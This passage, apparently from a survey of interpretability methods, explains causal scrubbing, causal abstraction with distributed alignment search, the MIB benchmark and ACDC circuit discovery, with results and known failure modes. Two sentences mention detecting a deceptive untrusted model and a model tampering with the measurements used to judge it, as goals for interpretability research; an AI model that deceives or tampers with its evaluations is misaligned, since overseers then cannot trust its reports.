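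Leaving four heads unscrubbed recovers 91%, but it doesn't explain what these heads do that is important. Three of them mostly attend to copies of the current token, wherever those occur. The team therefore claimed that these heads behave as if they attended only to the current token, and scrubbed the difference between that and their actual behavior. This lowered the score to 86%, but the team preferred the hypothesis because it was more specific. A further revision, covering cases in which the previous-token head attends elsewhere, raised the score to 89%.

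Even this version is mostly a claim about localisation. It specifies which paths and positions carry information to the induction heads, but its interpretation graph is just the model's own graph with some edges missing. When Redwood Research described the experiment to some of the researchers who had written about induction heads, they predicted roughly how low the standard account would score.

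### The IOI circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later scrubbed its circuit at Redwood Research. He kept the paper's attention heads, with their connections split by query, key, value and token position, and ran everything else on sentences with the same template but different names. The paper hadn't explained the MLP layers, so he first let them work normally on every path in the circuit. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. In a stricter version, which allowed only direct connections between heads inside the circuit, it fell to 0.83, or 22%.

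These scores are far below the 87% in the paper, and Variengien gave two reasons. Resampling reduces performance more than mean ablation does on this task, and scrubbing tests paths, whereas the paper's faithfulness test keeps or removes whole heads. In the paper's test, a name mover can still use the output of a head in the circuit through a connection the diagram leaves out.

The results were also very noisy. Across 100 sentences, the standard deviation of the logit difference was 2.13 in both versions, larger than either average. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to seriously undermine the paper's claims. He suspected that the circuit was still one of the best small sets of paths anyone could pick, and that many other paths also matter but nobody knows how to describe them briefly.

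### Cost and missing data

The algorithm visits a node of the interpretation once for every path from that node to the output. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. If each layer has two nodes, each connected to both nodes in the next layer, the number of paths doubles with every layer, reaching 1,024 after ten layers and more than a billion after thirty. In the discussion under the original post, Redwood Research acknowledged the problem and mentioned several attempts to fix it.

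Another difficulty is that replacements must match exactly. If a node of I has the value 0.50 on one input and 0.51 on another, the algorithm won't swap them, even though a reasonable researcher would expect the swap to be harmless. Redwood Research considers this inconsistent with its own practice of accepting hypotheses that recover much less than 100% of the loss.

Sometimes the dataset contains no other text that matches. A hypothesis might depend on a particular first name appearing at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text and a particular surname at 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text on the web fits, so the algorithm can only replace it with itself, and the claim goes untested. Generating matching texts would solve this in cases where someone knows how to do it.

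### False hypotheses that pass

If two features always occur together in the test data, causal scrubbing can't show which one the model uses, because both permit the same swaps. If they only tend to occur together, a hypothesis that names the wrong feature will score slightly lower, as happened with the parenthesis checker.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for failures of the method by scrubbing small programs whose workings they already knew. Their first results were encouraging. They took a program that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses, and those that differed only in the order of the first two digits had equal losses.

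They then found false hypotheses that score 100%. In one example, a program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always too high by 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces that number with a random 1 or −1. In half of the cases the number stays the same, so the error is still 2. In a quarter, a −1 replaces a 1 and cancels the program's mistake, so the error is 0. In the remaining quarter, a 1 replaces a −1 and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Looking at individual examples would have shown that the hypothesis was false. Scheurer and colleagues recommend doing this, particularly for models that perform poorly, since these leave more room for errors to cancel.

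They also warned that scrubbing can't distinguish between different ways of computing the same function. The claim "this part sorts a list" passes whichever sorting algorithm the model uses. A reply to *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* pointed out that this is true only when the interpretation treats sorting as a single node. If the interpretation splits quicksort into several nodes and the model actually uses mergesort, scrubbing will break the model.

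Chan and colleagues give an example that resembles the negative name movers. An induction head adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, another head subtracts 3, and other parts of the model add 3. The total is 10, so the induction head seems to account for all of it, and the researcher misses the other two mechanisms because they cancel out.

Their most extreme example is a game in which the model must guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that the model cannot compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also decline to answer, for 0 points. It guesses in easy mode and declines in hard mode, averaging 0.25 points. Suppose we test the absurd hypothesis that the model knows every answer in hard mode. For a hard example whose answer is 1, scrubbing may substitute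 any input on which the model would output 1 under the hypothesis. Half of these are easy examples on which the model guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore gives the right answer to half the hard examples, and its average rises to about 2.6 points, because the hypothesis supplied the correct answers through the choice of substitutes.

In all these cases, scrubbing breaks a correlation that had been hurting the model's performance, and the improvement offsets an error in the researcher's hypothesis. For this reason, Redwood Research gave up hope of a checker that accepts only true explanations, the way a proof checker in mathematics accepts only valid proofs. It suspects that no efficient checker could reject every false explanation.

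As a remedy, Chan and colleagues proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original and the adversary's version allow it. In the logit example, the adversary would add the head that subtracts 3, and the total would fall to 7, revealing the gap.

On the parenthesis checker, for example, the team made the claim about head 2.1 more specific by splitting its input at each position into several terms and drawing each from a different string. The score should have dropped, but it rose from 77% to 84% because mixing the terms diluted a stray signal that the hypothesis didn't explain. The team didn't trust the improvement, because an adversary could have brought the score back to 77% by asking for the terms to come from the same string again, which the hypothesis also permits.

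Nobody has turned this into a working procedure. Researchers may redraw the model's graph, so the adversary may too, and two redrawn graphs can be impossible to combine. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies formal explanations of neural networks, had worked on this problem without solving it. Chan and colleagues also didn't know how to reward specific explanations over vague ones, or how to keep the adversary's additions readable.

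### Searching for hypotheses automatically

Causal scrubbing only tests hypotheses, but Redwood Research hoped from the start to use it to find them automatically too. Researchers would define a space of possible hypotheses, and an optimiser would search it for the best-scoring ones. A commenter on Redwood Research's post described a simple version that had already proved easy to run, which resamples each component, keeps those with the largest effect, and then does the same for the components that feed into them. ACDC, which causal scrubbing partly inspired, searches in a similar way.

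Redwood Research also experimented with a continuous version of causal scrubbing, in which the hypothesis assigns each swap a probability instead of either permitting or forbidding it. Inputs with nearly equal values can then replace each other often, and very different ones rarely. Because a small change to the hypothesis now produces a small change in the score, gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can search for a better hypothesis step by step. Some basic questions remained open, including how to combine two such hypotheses into one.

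False hypotheses that pass the test are a much bigger problem for an automated search than for a careful person. Chan and colleagues thought that a researcher working in good faith would never propose most of their counterexamples, and that a reviewer would easily spot them. But an optimiser will settle on any false hypothesis that happens to score well. Chan and colleagues wanted a test strong enough to let people use explanations from a researcher or an AI system without having to trust the source. They also hoped to use explanations that nobody could read. For instance, a program might detect deception by comparing the structure of the explanations for a trusted model's behaviour and an untrusted model's.

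### What the percentages mean

Chan and colleagues recommended causal scrubbing as the default test for mechanistic explanations until a better one was found. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, became less sure within months. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, he said his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but when the score was lower, he couldn't tell whether the explanation was right apart from some minor factors or too incomplete to be useful.

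Shlegeris cited scores "like 20% and 50%" for the induction heads and the parenthesis checker, but the published results are 35% to 91% and 72% to 93%. His figures do match Variengien's 22% and 50% for the IOI circuit, so he may have mixed up the experiments. Or he may have been thinking of unpublished runs, since the induction scores are lower when the test covers all tokens and not just those where induction helps.

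He suggested keeping loss recovered as a target for finding explanations but judging the explanations by what people can do with them. A good explanation might help someone construct inputs that fool the model, or tell which of two mechanisms it is using. Developers already treat language models this way, training them to predict text but judging them largely on whether they write well. Chan and colleagues had recommended something similar in a footnote to their original write-up.

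Shlegeris was more pessimistic in a later, longer review of the work. He still considered the metric the most reasonable one by a wide margin, and doubted that anything simpler could score a whole explanation with a single number. But he thought its main contribution was negative. He believed that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that nobody would. The results helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months later, and he was glad of it. He advised people who study model internals to measure success on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to judge it.

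Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Shlegeris attributed this partly to the difficulty of implementing it and partly to incentives. In his view, the method makes explanations look bad because they are bad, and researchers have little reason to run a test that will embarrass them.

One early commenter welcomed causal scrubbing but worried that it set the bar too high for a legitimate circuit. A commenter replying to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* rejected this complaint, arguing that scrubbing tests a prediction that follows from the hypothesis, that all these swaps together will leave average performance unchanged. A false hypothesis can pass because its prediction may still be true. The second commenter found it much harder to see how a true hypothesis could fail, but was unsure how much a middling score should count against a hypothesis. This reply seems more convincing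 than the complaint when a hypothesis claims to describe the whole mechanism. A claim to have found only the most important heads doesn't imply that prediction, so a low score doesn't refute it.

Another commenter on Redwood Research's post disputed that the method had achieved so little. They said that people had used it on many toy models with decent success, and that their own version had largely confirmed an earlier explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic. Thomas Kwa asked Shlegeris whether he was also pessimistic about unlabelled circuits, such as those ACDC finds, if they performed well on a practical task. The person who answered thought Shlegeris was pessimistic only about explanations a human can fully understand. They had no strong opinion on unlabelled circuits, and expected the answer to depend on the model's architecture and on how small the circuit had to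 be.

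## Causal abstraction and learned alignments

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the model's performance unchanged. Atticus Geiger and other researchers at Stanford University have developed a family of tests whose replacements are meant to change the output. In these tests, the hypothesis is an algorithm with named variables, and it predicts each change. If the network implements the algorithm, changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching activation in the network should produce the same output. Researchers then call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

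### Swapping a variable

Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that adds three numbers correctly. It has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then combines them:

S = x1 + x2, w = x3, output = S + w

To test whether L3 stores S, a researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the base (1, 3, 5). S is 4 and the output is 9.
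2. Run it on the source (4, 5, 6). S is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the base, but give L3 the activation it had on the source. If L3 stores S, the network should output 14.

This swap, called an interchange intervention, can distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every ordinary input. If the network instead added the last two numbers first and stored their sum in L3, the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12.

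A single match is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps

If the algorithm has several variables, a single test can take each variable's value from a different source input. A network can answer every question correctly and still have a low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) if it reaches the answers in a different way from the algorithm. The same comparison can also be used in training to push a network to adopt the structure of a chosen algorithm.

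The formal definition of causal abstraction is stricter than IIA. It requires a map from the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables, and the network and algorithm must agree on every variable after every intervention. Interchange interventions make it unnecessary to write that map, because running both systems on the same source input supplies matching values. However, IIA compares only the final outputs. If a network always gave the same output, any algorithm that also always gave that output would score 100%, even if the network performed none of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

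In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing in terms of this theory. They had to extend the theory first, because earlier versions assumed that each variable had a separate set of neurons. In real networks, several variables often share neurons.

### Where the two tests disagree

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects.

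Suppose someone claims that L1, L2 and L3 each hold a complete copy of the input, and that the network computes the total from the copy in L3. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing may swap activations only between identical inputs. It therefore replaces every activation with itself, and the hypothesis would get a perfect score on any network. An interchange intervention shows that the hypothesis is wrong. When the intervention takes L3's activation from (4, 5, 6), the hypothesis predicts 15, but the network outputs 14.

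The opposite can happen when researchers swap only one variable at a time, as early versions of the method did. For example, a network might have five identical parts that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, with the majority deciding the output. Under a false hypothesis, two parts check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both, and the output is "yes" when at least four of the five checks pass. A single swap never changes the output of either the network or the hypothesized algorithm, so the IIA is 100%.

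Causal scrubbing replaces all five activations together. On the input 7, it may give the first two parts their activations from 18, which is also at least 5, and the next two their activations from 1. The real parts all output "no" on 18 and 1, so the majority can flip. If the only inputs are 1, 7 and 18, all equally likely, the network wrongly rejects 7 with probability 5/16. Later versions of interchange interventions, which swap several variables at once, also reject this hypothesis.

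Causal scrubbing is still stricter in one respect, because it samples inputs separately for each path. A component can therefore send different values to different downstream components, whereas an interchange intervention sends all of them the same value. But an interchange intervention takes little more compute than an ordinary run, and IIA scores each swap separately, so errors can't cancel out as they can in causal scrubbing.

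These examples are contrived, and in practice the two tests probably agree on most hypotheses.

### Learning where the network stores a variable

To swap a variable, researchers need to know where the network stores it. It might be in one neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction across thousands of them. At first, they narrowed down the candidates with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from the activations. In 2023, Geiger's group automated the search with distributed alignment search (DAS).

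DAS takes the activation vector at a chosen layer and token and rotates it into a new set of coordinates. It swaps some of those coordinates between base and source, then rotates the result back:

new activation = R⁻¹ [ (1 − M) × R(base) + M × R(source) ]

R is the rotation, and M is a mask with a 1 for each coordinate to take from the source and a 0 for the rest. The network finishes its run from the new activation. If its output differs from the algorithm's, gradient descent adjusts R but leaves the network's weights unchanged.

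The researcher still has to decide how many coordinates to swap. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, finding the best choice could take 1,024 searches. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed this step with Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of coordinates. Its mask starts soft, so a coordinate can come partly from each input. The mask then sharpens during training until every value is 0 or 1.

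They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The team wrote four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly, and looked for their variables in seven of the model's 32 layers:

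| What the algorithm's variables record | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Both limits, as a single variable | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against each limit. This hypothesis scored clearly higher than the midpoint and single-variable hypotheses, but the scores don't measure completeness. As with causal scrubbing, a less specific hypothesis scored higher, since the algorithm with one check outscored the one with both even though it leaves the upper limit unexplained.

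The alignments also carried over to new prompts. One trained on the limits 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.94 on those limits and 0.95 on the limits 2.51 and 5.51. For the algorithm with two checks, the IIA was still 0.83 when the team put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was 0.71, which suggests that the model runs much the same procedure when it fails. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the activation vector.

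Boundless DAS finds where an algorithm's variables are in the network, but people still have to write the algorithm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only the algorithms they had thought of. A failed search doesn't rule an algorithm out, because the network might store its variables in a form that no rotation can isolate.

### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom the test becomes empty. Every algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of every network, under five assumptions:

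- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information, so an activation vector identifies the input that produced it.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
- The network solves the task.

The map can then act roughly like a very large lookup table. The swapped pieces identify the inputs they came from, and those inputs determine the algorithm's answer. The map only has to return an activation vector that makes the later layers produce that answer. It therefore performs the computation that a researcher using the test would attribute to the network.

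The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They began with a small three-layer network that takes four items and computes whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. When they used rotations as the map, the IIA for the two intermediate comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, as if the network no longer stored them there in an accessible form. When they used an invertible neural network instead, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even when the network under study was untrained, with random weights.

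The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item and computes everything else at the end. Its IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present in the network but the maps were too small to find it.

The team then studied IOI in four Pythia language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a flexible map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. The largest model starts to get IOI right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including the start.

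One reply is to keep the map linear. For the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as a useful measure should. But restricting the map this way assumes that networks store information linearly, and growing evidence suggests they don't always. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned some of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results more believable but couldn't formally justify this view. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and never settled it.

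Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The perfect scores on untrained models came from sentences the map hadn't seen, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough. But the IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

Wu and colleagues had seen something similar when they ran Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model with random weights. It found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, barely above the 66% they would have got by always giving the most common answer. The IIA then dropped to 0% on all the changed prompts, and on a second random model. Alpaca's alignments held up under the same changes, which is better evidence than their original scores. A high IIA from a flexible map is very weak evidence about the network when it is measured on more of the same kind of input.

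### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, has a separate track for locating variables. The benchmark supplies the algorithm, and a method has to find the part of the activation vector that holds a given variable. One of the algorithms adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the algorithm carries the one and outputs 42. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry, so replacing the first sum's carry variable with the second's should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The test uses only inputs that the model gets right.

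The results below are for Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average IIA across layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Position of the right answer, simple multiple choice | The same, science questions | Carry | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78 (93) | 74 (84) | 52 (66) | 69 (77) |
| Mask over single coordinates | 57 (66) | 69 (82) | 52 (64) | 64 (69) |
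| Mask over principal components | 65 (76) | 72 (83) | 47 (61) | 65 (78) |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 56 (66) | 55 (67) | 41 (60) | 64 (73) |
| Whole vector | 49 (69) | 47 (72) | 35 (46) | 52 (61) |

DAS has the highest average in every column, although it only ties for the carry. It has an advantage because it can build new directions to suit the algorithm, while the masks can only choose among existing ones, such as the main axes along which activations vary (principal components) or the features in a trained dictionary (a sparse autoencoder). Even so, it is surprising that Mueller and colleagues found the dictionaries no better than the raw coordinates of the vector, since researchers train them to separate a model's concepts.

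Swapping the whole vector did much better when the variable was the answer itself, reaching 100% in Llama's best layer on both kinds of multiple-choice question. In late layers, the vector at the last token may contain little except the coming answer, so this success doesn't show that a method can separate one variable from another. The carry was hard for every method, and in the smaller Gemma-2 2B none got above 46%. These models may not carry the one as the algorithm does, or they may store the carry in a form that the methods can't isolate, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

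### Testing the test

To test whether IIA can distinguish correct explanations from wrong ones, researchers need systems whose correct explanation they already know. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s processor and a transformer compiled from a known program. It pairs each correct explanation with deliberately broken versions and compares how reliably more than thirty measures tell them apart. Measures based on causal abstraction were the most reliable.

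IIA detected only two of the six faults in a harder set of small tests, each with one planted fault that was difficult to see from ordinary behaviour. In two of the four cases it missed, a part that the explanation left out still affected the result.

Méloux and colleagues proposed a replacement, the causal abstraction error, which caught all six faults. It translates the system's internal state into the algorithm's variables and averages the mismatch over many interventions. It also disturbs the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, much as causal scrubbing does. Without this step, it missed the same two faults. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare errors take more to find. The expected number is about 38 for an error that appears on one input in 15.

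The new measure needs an explicit translation map, which IIA was designed to avoid. Méloux and colleagues wrote these maps by hand, and they acknowledge that a complicated enough map could still make a bad explanation pass. Most of their ten systems had no left-out parts to disturb, so the evidence for that step comes mainly from the small tests.

A middling score is hard to interpret even when the measure is sound. An IIA of 0.78 could mean that the hypothesis is slightly wrong on every input, or that it is exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by connecting two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

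They tried this on a copy of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute (A and B) or C. They started with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer, and DAS found a place in the middle of the network where this hypothesis had an IIA of 0.78. The inputs split into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true, so they added "A and B" to the algorithm as a variable. Repeating the procedure on the new variable separated A from B. The resulting algorithm matched the formula as written, not the equivalent (A or C) and (B or C).

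Another test used Gemma-2 2B, which had to recall who did what from a list of ten people and their actions. The hypothesis was that the model looks up a person by their position in the list. It held for the first three positions and the last, but failed for those in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting the results for each position, whereas this test found it through the grouping.

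A third test, on facts about cities, shows that a high IIA within a group can be misleading. The team used a variant of DAS to find where Llama-3.1 8B stores a city's language, and the IIA was only 14.3%. It rose to about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking ones. But swapping the language of two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so an alignment that did nothing would also score well there. Li and colleagues likewise concluded that the alignment hadn't captured language in general.

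In the logic task, the grouping pointed to the variables missing from the algorithm, helping with a step that DAS leaves to people. A person still had to recognise what distinguished the groups and turn it into a new variable. The method also needs a task and an initial hypothesis, and Li and colleagues have tried it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

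## ACDC, a greedy search for the circuit

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both begin with a human-written hypothesis. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), introduced by Conmy and colleagues, needs only a graph of the model, two matched sets of prompts, a measure and a threshold. It uses these to produce a subgraph, automating the pruning that researchers used to do by hand.

### The algorithm

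Let G be the full graph, H the subgraph that remains at a given moment, and τ (tau) the threshold. To evaluate H, ACDC patches every edge outside it with corrupted values, as in the faithfulness test, and computes KL(G‖H), the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the patched model's. The search goes as follows:

1. Set H to the whole of G.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
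3. Take the next node v, and pick one of the edges that enter it, w → v.
4. Remove that edge from H to get a trial subgraph, H_new, and evaluate it.
5. If KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) < τ, make the cut permanent. Otherwise, put the edge back.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other edge into v, then go back to step 3. When no nodes are left, return H.

Because ACDC works backwards from the output, it doesn't keep edges that lead to dead ends. Once it has cut every edge leaving a component, that component can no longer affect the output. Cutting the component's incoming edges then doesn't change the KL divergence, so ACDC cuts them all too.

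The search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best decision it can about one edge at a time and never revisits that decision. It tests each edge in the subgraph left by earlier cuts, so whether an edge is kept can depend on the order of testing.

The threshold τ limits how much each cut can raise the KL divergence, but not the total increase. With τ at 0.01, a thousand cuts that each raise the divergence by 0.001 would all pass, and together they would raise it by 1. For comparison, the hand-made IOI circuit has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the full model. The finished circuit therefore needs a separate check of how well it reproduces the behaviour.

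### Every subgraph is a small hypothesis

ACDC grew out of causal scrubbing, and Conmy and colleagues explain the relation in an appendix. Each subgraph that ACDC tries is a very restricted causal scrubbing hypothesis, in which a path through the model either matters completely or doesn't matter at all. If a path matters, the hypothesis treats its value as unique to each input, so no other input can replace that one and the path always runs on the clean prompt. The paths that don't matter all take their values from the same corrupted prompt, whereas Redwood Research's causal scrubbing algorithm draws several random inputs.

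In this view, the search starts from the safest hypothesis, that everything matters. This hypothesis permits no replacements and explains nothing. Each cut makes the hypothesis slightly stronger, and ACDC keeps the cut if the new hypothesis does almost as well as the previous one.

With this restriction, each hypothesis takes little compute to test. Full causal scrubbing may have to follow an exponential number of paths, while ACDC needs one run of the model per prompt for each edge. But the restriction also limits ACDC to localisation. It can find that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit feed the name movers, but not whether they pass on a position or a name, because the three-name corrupted prompts remove both. Conmy and colleagues suggested that future work could automate this step too, by systematically varying the corrupted prompts to find out what each part does.

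They see ACDC as a first, coarse pass over the model, after which causal scrubbing can test a detailed claim about what the parts ACDC keeps represent.

### Recovering circuits that people had already found

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC mainly by checking whether it could rediscover known circuits. Their best-known result is on Greater-Than, the task with the war dates. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. The earlier manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in its circuit. However, Conmy and colleagues' version of that manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

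On IOI, a run with a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the hand-made circuit. The nine heads are enough to do the task and belong to three of the circuit's seven classes. Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves about which three, listing the previous-token heads as found in one passage and as missed in the next. The run used 50 sentences from a single template, which made the task easier than in the original study, which used 15 templates.

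Because a single good run may be partly due to a lucky threshold, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds. At each one, they recorded the share of the hand-made circuit's edges that ACDC kept and the share of all other edges that it kept by mistake. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the results across thresholds. A perfect search scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. They joined the measured points in the most pessimistic way, which lowers the scores somewhat.

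They also varied the measure and the ablation. The task's own measure was the logit difference for IOI and Docstring, the probability difference for Greater-Than, and the squared distance from the right answer for two toy models. The table gives ACDC's AUC for individual edges:

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task's own measure, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zero ablation | Task's own measure, zero ablation |
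|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Toy model: share of x's in a list | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Toy model: reverse a list | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

In the first column, ACDC outperformed both subnetwork probing and head importance scores on all three language tasks. But the run that found the 68 Greater-Than edges belongs to the second column, because it used the probability difference, for which ACDC's score over all thresholds was only 0.461. The result is real, but someone who didn't already know the circuit would have had no obvious way to choose the threshold that produced it.

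The toy models are tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from known algorithms, so their correct circuits are certain. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. With corrupted prompts, ACDC would always discard components that use only a token's position, because the position is the same in the clean and corrupted inputs and patching these components changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs so that ACDC could find them, but it still did badly.

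### Docstring and the trouble with answer keys

For Docstring, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's circuits directly with the two hand-made versions, the eight heads with all their connections and the specific edges that had been only a guess:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
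| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| By hand: eight heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| By hand: proposed edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the 37 proposed edges and performs the task about as badly. The 98-edge circuit does much better than either, and it beats the eight heads on both measures with about a fifth as many edges. A search can therefore closely match the proposed circuit and still return one that performs the task badly.

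The results for heads are more encouraging. The 34-edge circuit contains five of the eight heads. Two of the missing three are irrelevant on these prompts, and the third, which has a supporting role, appears in ACDC's larger circuits. ACDC also found head 1.0, which would count as an error if the circuit were scored against the original eight heads. The original researchers had added this head later to improve their circuit's performance, and ACDC showed for the first time how it connects to the rest of the circuit.

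The manual study found that head 1.4 does two different jobs at two token positions, but none of the ACDC circuits include this distinction. Conmy and colleagues gave each head a single set of nodes covering every position, because splitting such long prompts by position would have made the search much slower.

Conmy and colleagues warned that all three language circuits are imperfect standards for judging ACDC. The researchers who made them often admitted that they didn't fully understand the mechanism, and they probably included edges that do nothing and missed others that matter more. Conmy and colleagues' edge-level version of the IOI circuit has an average logit difference of 3.24 on the test prompts, against 4.11 for the full model, so it leaves something out. The AUC scores measure how closely ACDC agrees with earlier researchers, which is only an approximate guide to whether its circuits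 are correct.

### Tests without an answer key

The induction task avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reference circuit. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model with two attention layers of eight heads each, using text with repeated pairs of tokens such as "Durs" and "ley". They measured how closely circuits of different sizes matched the full model on new text. Among circuits with more than 20 of the graph's 305 edges, ACDC's matched the model slightly better than circuits of similar size found by other methods. One of ACDC's circuits included the two known induction heads and a previous-token head.

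A search that tries thousands of subgraphs might also find one that appears to perform the task by accident. To check this, Conmy and colleagues scrambled the model by shuffling the weights that each layer's heads use for queries, keys and values, along with the biases of any MLPs. This destroys whatever the model has learned but keeps general properties such as the typical size of its activations. They used each method to search the scrambled model for a subgraph that reproduces the original model's predictions. A reliable method should fail to find one, because no such circuit should exist.

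All the methods came much closer to the original predictions on the trained model than on the scrambled one. With zero ablation, head importance scores and subnetwork probing still made some progress on the scrambled model, and subnetwork probing also made a little with corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that aren't there. The test gives some evidence that the methods don't invent whole circuits, but it can't show whether a particular edge in a trained model's circuit belongs there.

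ACDC has also helped with a behaviour whose circuit was unknown. Another group used it to study how GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They gave the important token positions their own nodes, and the busiest node in the resulting circuit was MLP layer 7 at the word "is", where a person would be unlikely to look for information about gender. The group then checked the attention patterns in ordinary runs and patched individual paths, and both supported the route through "is". Other researchers studying sentiment later found a similar pattern, in which a model gathers information at an apparently uninformative word.

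### Small choices, different circuits

The results in the AUC table depend heavily on the measure, partly because ACDC can over-optimise a task's own measure by removing edges that lower the score. Some of the small IOI circuits in these experiments reached logit differences above 15.

Conmy and colleagues tried having ACDC match the model's logit difference instead of using KL divergence, but this was unstable. In an early version of the algorithm, the circuit's logit difference could move between 1.5 and 5.0 within one run, while the model's was 3.55. Whenever it was too high, the search removed helpful parts that it would have kept if it had been too low. KL divergence avoids this problem because it can't fall below zero, and they called it "the least flawed" of the measures they tried.

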